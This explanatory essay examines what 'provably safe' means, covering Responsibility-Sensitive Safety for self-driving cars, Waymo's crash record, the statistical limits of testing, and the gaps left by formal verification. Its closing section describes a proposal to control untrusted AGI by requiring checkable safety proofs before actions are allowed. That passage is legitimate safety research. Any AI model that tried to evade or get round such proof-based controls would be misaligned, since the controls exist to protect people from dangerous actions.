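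They start by showing why the wider goal fails. They define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other vehicles close in front, behind and on both sides. Whether it brakes, accelerates, swerves or holds its course, one of the others can still hit it. A regulator could forbid self-driving cars to get into that position, but any highway with more than two lanes leads to it, so the ban "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Even staying there would not be absolutely safe, because people also drive into parked cars. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, a separate German group, agree in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour alone.

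The replacement goal is that a self-driving car should never cause an accident. Human drivers do not aim for absolute safety either. The law expects them to take reasonable care, and they assume that other people will mostly do the same. RSS turns this idea into five rules:

- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if somebody else fails to give it.
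- Take care where you can't see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

This guarantees zero risk from one named cause, the car's own failure to follow the rules. The guarantee covers the car's decisions but not its sensing. If the sensors miss a lorry, the car may follow every rule and still drive into it. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore accept a probability of death of one in a billion per hour of driving. They wanted a proof for the decisions because they estimated that testing them on the road would take around thirty billion miles after every change to the software.

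### How far behind is far enough

The rule against running into the vehicle ahead needs a safe following distance. Let *u* be the speed of the rear car and *v* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes up to *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The minimum safe gap is then

*d* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*),

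or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *uρ* | how far the rear car goes at its present speed before it brakes | 15.0 |
| ½*aρ*² | the extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.3 |
| (*u* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) | how far it then needs to stop | 120.1 |
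| *v*²/(2*B*) | how far the front car goes while stopping (subtracted) | 56.3 |

The safe gap is about 79 metres. Most of that distance comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both cars were certain to brake at 8 m/s², 19 metres would be enough.

If the front car has better brakes than the formula assumes and slows at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres instead of 56. The safe gap is then about 90 metres, so a car that left 79 is 11 metres short. If the rear car accelerates while responding and then brakes at exactly 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at about 34 km/h. Braking at 4.5 m/s² instead would avoid the collision, so a crash is far from certain, but the guarantee no longer holds. The rear car cannot prevent this by driving carefully, because it cannot determine exactly how hard the car ahead can brake.

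Engineers could make the assumption safer by raising *B*. If they assume that the car ahead can stop instantly, the gap grows from 79 metres to 135. But this cuts the number of cars a lane can carry from about 1,290 an hour to about 770, if cars are 4.5 metres long and every driver leaves the full gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since the choice determines what every driver may assume about everyone else.

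### What the proof covers

A safe distance now does not obviously guarantee safety later, because a harmless-looking move can lead to a crash many seconds afterwards. The proof deals with this by induction, which means showing that if the car is safe at one stage, it will also be safe at the next:

1. The car begins at a safe distance from the one ahead.
2. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car starts braking within *ρ* seconds and continues until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
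3. The gap was safe a moment earlier, so there is just enough room to do this even if the car ahead brakes at *B* all the way to a standstill.
4. The car therefore gets back to a safe gap, or stops and waits for one, without a collision, and the argument starts again from step 1.

In traffic, the car calculates its response to each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest limit. The researchers designed the rules so that these responses never conflict.

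If everyone on the road, including pedestrians, follows the rules, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and prove it even for roads where parked vehicles and buildings block the view.

If only one car follows the rules, the proof guarantees much less. On a single-lane road, that car will never run into the back of another, provided the car ahead does not brake harder than *B* or reverse. In a middle lane, it can still be hit from any side. If all road users can see each other and the rule-following car collides with one of them, the other road user must have broken a rule.

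Even this fails when something blocks the view. Suppose a self-driving car is following a van at a safe distance. The van swerves at the last moment to avoid a broken-down car, and the self-driving car has no room to swerve and hits the broken-down car. The self-driving car is not responsible, because it was allowed to assume that the van would keep a safe distance from anything in front of it. The van broke a rule but did not hit anything. According to RSS, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for this crash.

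Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), says it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate traffic accidents, because other drivers may not follow the rules. He also points out that each proof covers only one kind of situation, such as following a car in a single lane, and that there are a huge number of these. Each proof also leaves out some physically possible events. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the car in front and stops it dead.

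### Ice, hills and eels

Unlike comets, ice is a common hazard. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how the formula works on real roads. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the three researchers, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the formula's problems.

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road. On a downhill slope at angle *θ*, the most it can slow down is

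*g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s², and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. On ice, *μ* may be 0.1. On a slope that drops one metre for every ten metres forward, the two terms then cancel, and the car cannot slow down at all. No following distance is long enough for a car that cannot stop.

Even on level ground, the safe gap depends enormously on grip. Koopman and colleagues calculated it for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with the rear car responding in half a second. These are their results for a front car that can brake at up to 1 *g*:

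| Braking the rear car can count on | Safe gap in metres |
|---|---|
| 0.05 *g* | 695 |
| 0.1 *g* | 338 |
| 0.3 *g* | 100 |
| 0.4 *g* | 70 |
| 0.6 *g* | 41 |

A car that always left enough room for the worst case would need a gap of nearly 700 metres, even on a dry summer's day, and few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it. But a gap of 41 metres is enough only if the road stays dry. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. On a snowy road, the front car can brake on a cleared track while the wheels of the car behind are on ice half a metre to the side.

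Koopman and colleagues list other ways the assumptions can fail. A boulder can fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could. The rear car's brakes can overheat. A lorry can spill its load and make the road slippery, and they cite a spill of slime eels as an example. A car could stop on an icy hill and slide backwards into the one behind.

Koopman and colleagues also found a problem with the formula itself, and they add a correction. The formula compares only where the two vehicles come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose a car at 30 m/s, able to brake at 8 m/s², is closing on a heavily loaded lorry that is doing 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe gap of about 9 metres. The car's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's, but the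 car would hit the lorry before either stopped. The real safe gap is about 21 metres. Mobileye's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one, but an engineer who adjusted the formula to suit the lorry would encounter them.

For the larger problem, Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry, flat highway at 55 miles an hour, or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers can then prove a safe distance for each set. The car might choose its set partly from indirect evidence, such as a near-freezing temperature, which makes ice on a bridge more likely. It can then drive normally on dry roads and still have a proven safe distance. But it can choose the wrong set, and if it treats a frozen bridge as dry, the proof for dry roads doesn't apply. Koopman and colleagues accept this limitation and aim to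 keep what engineers can prove separate from what the car has to estimate.

### Having an accident and causing one

David Manheim's 2024 essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* uses RSS as an example of how proofs can help in the physical world. Manheim suggests letting an AI system drive while a simpler program, which engineers can prove correct, blocks any action that would break the rules. In a version Hasuo describes, a complex controller drives as long as the safety condition holds, and a simple controller takes over and brakes when the condition is about to fail. If no rule covers the situation, the complex controller drives as well as it can.

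Manheim originally wrote that if everyone followed the rules, these cars would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A reader objected that even with every sensor working, the car might underestimate how slippery the road was, or its software might misread the road's layout. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors.

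The same reader complained that RSS did not mention pedestrians. The complaint was wrong, as the reader later partly conceded. In a residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority, and a car must always be able to stop at least half a metre short of someone standing in the road. On other roads, a car may drive as if people on the pavement will stay there. If someone steps out far enough ahead, the car must stop, but if they step out too close and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

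The critic still objected that people want proof that certain outcomes will not happen, and do not care about responsibility for its own sake. A car with inaccurate assumptions about pedestrians could drive recklessly among them and still comply with RSS. Manheim answered that a system that had to prevent every harm around it would need the powers of a "universal dictator". He points out in the essay that people do not blame a driver if someone has maliciously removed a stop sign.

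Manheim is right that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, as the car in the middle lane shows. The critic's concern is still reasonable, because someone choosing between two taxis will want to know how likely each is to crash, and they can't learn that from a proof about responsibility.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, raised a broader objection: nobody can prove safety in an open world, he argued, because the car would need a perfect measure of its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. He proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from", and suggested measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the phrase and added it to his title. By Dietterich's measure, allowing for a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 is progress, and it requires 11 more metres of road.

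### Cause or blame?

Naumann and colleagues summarise RSS as a promise that self-driving cars will never cause an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues more often write about "blame" and "responsibility". They define a road user as responsible for an accident if it did not respond to the danger as the rules require.

Under this definition, a car that always follows the rules is never responsible for an accident, whatever the rules are. If the only rule were to keep the headlights on, a car with its lights on could drive into a wall without being responsible for the crash. RSS is more than a definition because it comes with a proof that nobody collides if everyone follows its rules, which would not be true of the headlight rule.

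A car can help cause a crash without being responsible for it under RSS. Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing steps out against a red light, 16 metres in front of a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h. With a response time of half a second, the car needs about 19 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it hits her. The car is not responsible under RSS, because it had a green light and she stepped out too close. But at 30 km/h it would have stopped in time, even with gentler braking, so its speed helped to cause the collision.

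So "cause" has partly come to mean "blame", with good reason. If a car counted as causing every crash that would not have happened without it, it would cause nearly every crash it was in, including those where someone ran into it at a red light. No carmaker could promise to avoid all of those. A car that slowed to 30 km/h at every green light would delay many people to guard against the few who ignore red ones. The last of the five rules still requires a car that is in the right to avoid other people's mistakes when it can do so without causing another crash.

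But the narrower promise also benefits the companies that make it. Hasuo notes that uncertainty about liability is a serious burden for makers of automated cars, and that RSS could be used to decide who is liable. A manufacturer would gain from assumptions that put more of the blame on other people, so regulators have another reason to set those assumptions themselves.

The public may not accept the distinction. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, suggests that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If a self-driving car hit a child whom most drivers would have slowed down for, proof that the car followed the rules would probably not reassure many people. It would be more accurate to promise that the car will follow the rules, and that there will be no crash if everyone else follows them too.

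### Crashes they were in, and crashes they were to blame for

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest public record with driverless cars. It is a separate company from Mobileye, so its record is evidence about driverless cars in general rather than about RSS.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That comes to about 180 crashes with injuries instead of just over 1,000. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles in which someone was injured, while human drivers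 would have had about 404.

Some of the other published figures count all crashes too, but insurance claims come closer to measuring blame:

| Who did the counting | What they counted | Waymo's miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | crashes with injuries, whoever was at fault | 271 million | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | crashes with serious injuries or deaths, whoever was at fault | 271 million | 95% fewer |
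| IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers | all crashes | 50 million | 68% fewer |
| Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers | claims for injuries | 25 million | 92% fewer |
| Swiss Re | claims for damage to property | 25 million | 88% fewer |

The Swiss Re figures appear in *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An insurer generally pays such a claim only if its customer is liable, so claims are a better measure than crash counts of how often the cars were to blame. They are still a rough measure, because some people who file claims turn out to be at fault themselves, and insurers sometimes settle to avoid a dispute. The claims data also cover less than a tenth of the miles in Waymo's own count.

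Waymo's comparison depends on how it estimates human crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company uses police reports and applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. The July 2026 IIHS study, an outside check, found 81% fewer injury crashes, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

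The figure for serious crashes is less certain because there were few of them. Clubic reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about three. If bad luck had raised that to nine, the reduction would have been about 84% instead of 95%.

Raw crash counts can make the same cars look much worse. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months, but those records include any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, even a scraped bumper. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

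Infobae notes that the human drivers Waymo is compared with include people in old cars without automatic emergency braking, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from newer equipment rather than better driving. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, also warned that the current system for collecting data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Figures for both involvement and blame are useful. If driverless cars kept braking so abruptly that people ran into them from behind, the other drivers would usually be liable, so claims against the driverless cars could fall even while they were in more crashes. Waymo's cars have had both fewer claims and fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, so they have not merely shifted the blame to other people. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately, so it is harder to say whether its cars also kill fewer people.

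## What tests and proofs can show

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver, which is still too few to say how often they kill people. Anyone who relies on testing to show that a failure is very rare has the same problem.

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing each time it runs, and the runs are independent. As two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a test of *n* runs has produced no failures, *p* could still be above zero. To find out how far above, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

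(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. More runs without a failure lower the bound, but no number of runs brings it to zero.

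A failure that happens on average once in 1,000 runs often won't appear in 1,000 test runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a failure has probability *p* in each trial, and *p* is below 0.1, the chance of seeing no failure in 1/*p* trials is at least 13.5%. Their proof uses a rough inequality, and for small *p* the true figure is about 37%. A company that tested a car for that long could easily mistake it for one that never crashes.

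### A billion hours

Aircraft engineers need some failures to happen less than once in a billion hours. The same rule works with hours in place of runs, so supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure:

| Units on test at once | Years without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 |
| 10 | 34,200 |
| 1,000 | 342 |
| 10,000 | 34 |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten units.

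Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with Bayes' theorem. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After a unit runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. For a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch a single unit run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

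Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one repair to under 0.1% after six. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. Waiting for the 23rd fault to appear would take about 340,000 years.

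Two teams can write the program separately so that one version catches the other's mistakes, but this helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a random half of the hard ones, and neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail together on 0.0025% of them. Because the failures are all among the hard inputs, both fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found this kind of overlap.

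Computers can now simulate tests far faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe how a simulator that has been shown to predict accidents correctly for one version of a car's software can mislead engineers about a new version. If the new version does something odd once in 100 million times, and this confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction.

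### "Extremely improbable" and "practically eliminated"

Aviation and nuclear regulators do not demand zero risk, but each has a phrase that stands in for it.

In aviation, any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that working life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of roughly one failure in a billion hours.

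European guidance arrives at the same figure from past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each no more than once per billion hours.

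The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure at exactly this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If a type had 100 kinds of failure, all exactly at the limit, its owners should expect about ten accidents. (Real designs presumably do better than the limit on most of them.)

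Because nobody can test for such rates, engineers rely mainly on analysis and on strict design rules, such as the rule that no single fault may be able to bring down the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini described the official approach to software as requiring a very low failure probability, then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could demonstrate that probability. Some readers called this a caricature, and the safety record of airliners suggests that the approach works well.

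The one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures depends on someone recognising which failures are catastrophic. Boeing's analysts had put a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software in a less serious category, so the limit did not apply to it. The malfunction led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Nuclear regulators apply the term "practically eliminated" to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it before people nearby could get away. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, such an accident is practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if experts can be highly confident that it is extremely unlikely.

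A reactor accident may be called "practically eliminated" because it is physically impossible or because it is extremely unlikely, and someone who hears only the phrase can't tell which. For example, an overheating core can produce hydrogen, which can explode in air. Some reactors have nitrogen in the sealed containment around the core, so the hydrogen there has no oxygen to burn with. A burst in the main steel vessel remains physically possible, but engineers argue from the quality of the steel, regular inspections and wide safety margins that it is extremely unlikely. Physical arguments can also have gaps. At Fukushima in 2011, the containments held nitrogen, but hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which were full of air, and exploded there.

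Limits on how often safety systems may fail have become stricter, but proving that a system meets them has not become easier. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the system that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England was allowed to fail no more than once in ten million emergencies. The limit for a later British design was one in a billion. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the later limit would take three billion realistic emergencies in a row without a failure.

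### Proving that a pump is safe

A test covers only the cases that someone tries, but a proof can cover infinitely many. Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient 1 mg of painkiller each time she presses a button, up to 10 mg a day. Its program for one day might be:

```
total = 0
each time the patient presses the button:
    if total + 1 <= 10:
        give 1 mg
        total = total + 1
```

Formal verification of this program has four steps:

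1. Engineers write a specification: the patient never gets more than 10 mg in the day.
2. They write a model of what each line does. In the model, "give 1 mg" delivers exactly 1 mg, and "total" is a whole number that changes only when the program changes it.
3. They prove that the modelled program meets the specification. The total starts at 0, which is no more than 10. If it is no more than 10 before a press, the pump either gives another 1 mg, which it does only if the new total is no more than 10, or does nothing. So the total is still no more than 10 after the press, and after any number of presses.
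4. A proof checker, which is itself a program, confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

The checker does not have to think of the proof, so it can be small and simple enough for people to examine closely.

Testing ten presses of the pump's button doesn't establish what the eleventh will do, whereas the proof covers even a patient who presses it a million times. But if a nurse changes the battery and the pump's stored total resets to zero, the patient could get 20 mg in a day. The proof is still correct, but it relies on a model in which the pump never loses its total.

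The specification can also be wrong. If the patient is a small child, 10 mg may be far too much, and the pump will deliver it as specified. A broken pump that never delivered any painkiller would also meet the specification. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called "inc" that should add one to a number but subtracts one. The function can be proved correct if the specification requires only that it turn one whole number into another.

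Every formal verification result shows that a specified failure cannot occur if the assumptions hold. This is a claim of zero risk from a named cause, and a good one, because engineers have to write down the failure and many of the assumptions precisely before they can prove anything.

Attempting a proof can also expose faults that tests would rarely find. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Anthropic used its AI model Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries, covering 239 of the points where other programs can call them. The proofs show that the code won't crash under stated conditions. The work revealed hundreds of hidden faults, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes.

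### Why one checker cannot judge every program

No program can examine every other program and always report correctly whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No single program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

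No checker can always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any program *Q* that has no access to the valve ever finishes. A new program that runs *Q* and then opens the valve would open it if and only if *Q* finishes, so checking the new program would settle the question. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *Q*. If one could, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish and then did the opposite, stopping if the prediction was that it would run forever and running forever if the prediction was that it would stop.

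The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, as the pump shows. Engineers can design a program so that it is easy to prove safe, and reject designs for which they can't find a proof. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". If they reject every program that gets this result, they will turn away some safe ones, but they will never accept a dangerous one as long as the checker is sound.

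Some of the safe programs that checkers reject have no proof of safety in the logic the checker uses. If every safe program had one, a checker could run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would open the valve or the search would find a proof that it never does. The checker could then decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

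The theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A checker could in principle work through every state of a real computer, which has finite memory, but even one kilobyte has about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to check.

### Verified software in use

seL4 is one of the best-known pieces of verified software. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In July 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its code behaves exactly as specified. They run hundreds of tests on every change and report that nobody has found a functional defect in the 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was completed.

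They are also unusually open about what could still go wrong. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes these things for granted, among others:

- about 340 lines of low-level code, on one type of processor, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct;
- the hardware works as the model predicts;
- the kernel manages the processor's cache, a small fast memory, correctly;
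- no device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

A separate proof shows that programs can't read each other's secrets, but it doesn't cover secrets that leak through the time an operation takes. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions for the processor, was correct. The developers have since removed that assumption on some processors by verifying the compiler's output.

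Over the years, seL4's developers have found defects in every class of unverified code. seL4 (2026), the July release notes, describes a fault that let a program with enough privileges crash the whole system. The fault was in cache handling, so it affected all earlier versions, including verified ones, on some 32-bit processors. For the next release, the developers audited code outside the proofs, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the faults they fixed.

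In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The record of seL4's verified code suggests that at least one now exists, although the main evidence is the developers' own count.

Another example is CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In a 2011 paper, Yang and colleagues compared the results that different compilers gave on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 new bugs, with some in every compiler they tested. CompCert's bugs were in parts the proof did not cover, such as the front end, which reads the source code. After about six years of processor time, they had found in its verified middle section none of the errors they had found in all the other compilers.

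Fonseca and colleagues did something similar in 2017 with three verified systems that share data between computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, and none was in the verified protocols.

A program with proofs of correctness can still fail if they leave even a small part uncovered. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program, lean-zip, and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 case in which the blogger had another AI agent attack the program with over 105 million malformed or random inputs. The attack found no memory faults in the verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the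 program if its header gave the size of its data as several exabytes, because nobody had verified the part that reads headers.

The attack also revealed a fault in the software that runs every program in the Lean language. To store *n* bytes, this software reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was the largest number the computer could hold, the sum wrapped round, like a car's mileage counter, to 23. The program then tried to put an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes.

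### Flaws inside the proof

Verified code can fail because its specifications and proofs can contain errors. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, found thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified encryption libraries. One had caused failures to decrypt messages in the Signal app. Nine of the flaws were in unverified code, and four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof.

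Bhargavan (2026), one of libcrux's developers, wrote in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He also wrote that most of the bugs users had found in an older library, HACL*, were in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, HACL*'s developers had twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

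| Software | Flaws in unverified code | Flaws in specifications or proofs | Flaws in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three data-sharing systems (2017) | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| lean-zip (2026) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | 9 | 4 | 0 |

These counts can't show how often verified software fails, because the researchers chose systems in which they hoped to find faults. The counts suggest that anyone checking such a system should start at the boundary between verified and unverified code, then read the specification.

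Ordinary tests can catch a wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes encryption software, written by AI agents, in which one routine packed two bits of a message into each number. That is correct for the smallest version of the encryption method but wrong for the larger ones. The proof checker accepted everything, and the software passed its tests for the smallest version. Only tests with known correct answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

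In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens exploited a subtler omission in Wi-Fi, where nobody had specified that a phone must install each encryption key only once. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages to set up the key, and researchers had proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret. Vanhoef and Piessens blocked the fourth message, so the router sent the third one again. The phone then installed the same key a second time and reset a counter that was supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. Once two packets were encrypted the same way, an attacker who knew the contents of one could work out the other. The attack didn't contradict the 2005 proof, because the key stayed secret.

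Mistakes in a proof checker are much rarer, according to Computer Things, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a way to get a false proof past Lean. Under Lean's logic, extracting one character from an impossibly distant position in a text gave an empty result, but Lean's compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick worked only if the proof relied on trusting compiled code, and Lean listed that trust among the proof's assumptions. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days.

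### If the assumptions may be false

The risk that a proof leaves open is at most the chance that any of its assumptions is false. Suppose a proof shows that a drug pump cannot give an overdose, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some assumption about the pump is false. The risk of an overdose is zero if the assumptions are true, so the total risk is at most 1 in 1,000. If only one false assumption in 50 would lead to an overdose, the actual risk is 1 in 50,000.

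Doubts about separate assumptions can add up. Ten assumptions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false also give a bound of 1 in 1,000. A more elaborate proof about the same pump would not lower this bound unless it removed an assumption or made one more certain.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg apply the lesson of Hansson's unsinkable ship to arguments that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. They distinguish between mistakes in the underlying theory, the model and the calculation. One of their examples is an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers' model treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert, but it fed the explosion, which was at least twice as powerful as they had predicted.

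A figure like 1 in 1,000 needs evidence, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Their 1993 paper gives a formula for someone with no prior opinion about a method. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twenty successes in twenty projects would leave a 1 in 22 chance that the next one fails, and reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 998 successes without a failure. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, even when everyone involved is honest.

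Putting a rough number on such doubts is easier to defend than leaving it out, which amounts to treating the doubt as zero, though an engineer could object that a made-up number is pointless. A rough figure also shows where more work would help. For seL4, that is mostly in the low-level code, the start-up code and the handling of hardware, which reviewers can examine without rereading the 10,000 lines that the proof covers.

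Testing is especially useful as a safeguard against a mistaken proof. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to combine the two. Suppose careful design and proof make engineers 95% confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. For someone with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 9% chance of another 10,000 hours without a failure. For these engineers, the chance is at least 96%, whatever the failure rate would be if the program did have faults. A program that failed often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed very rarely would probably last the extra 10,000 hours too.

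Testing an aircraft for 10,000 hours could support its first 100,000 hours of service, and a clean record in service could then support a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the earliest passengers face a higher estimated risk per hour than later ones. They also warn that the calculation assumes the future will be like the past, so engineers have to consider separately how a software update or a change in the aircraft's surroundings might affect safety.

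## Can an AI system be proved safe?

A drug pump's program is a few lines long, and a hospital can state exactly how much painkiller is too much. An advanced AI system is vastly larger, and people want it not to hurt anyone, which is harder to state exactly. Some researchers still believe that proofs can make such systems safe, and a few believe that only proofs can.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They reason that no system, however clever, can prove something false or do something impossible. A simple program can check a proof, even though finding one may take great intelligence. People could therefore require an AI system they don't trust to supply a proof that an action is safe before letting it take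 that action.

In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposed safeguards, computer chips would run only programs that come with proofs of good behaviour. The laboratory's DNA machine would make only sequences that come with a proof of safety, and drones without such a proof would not fly.

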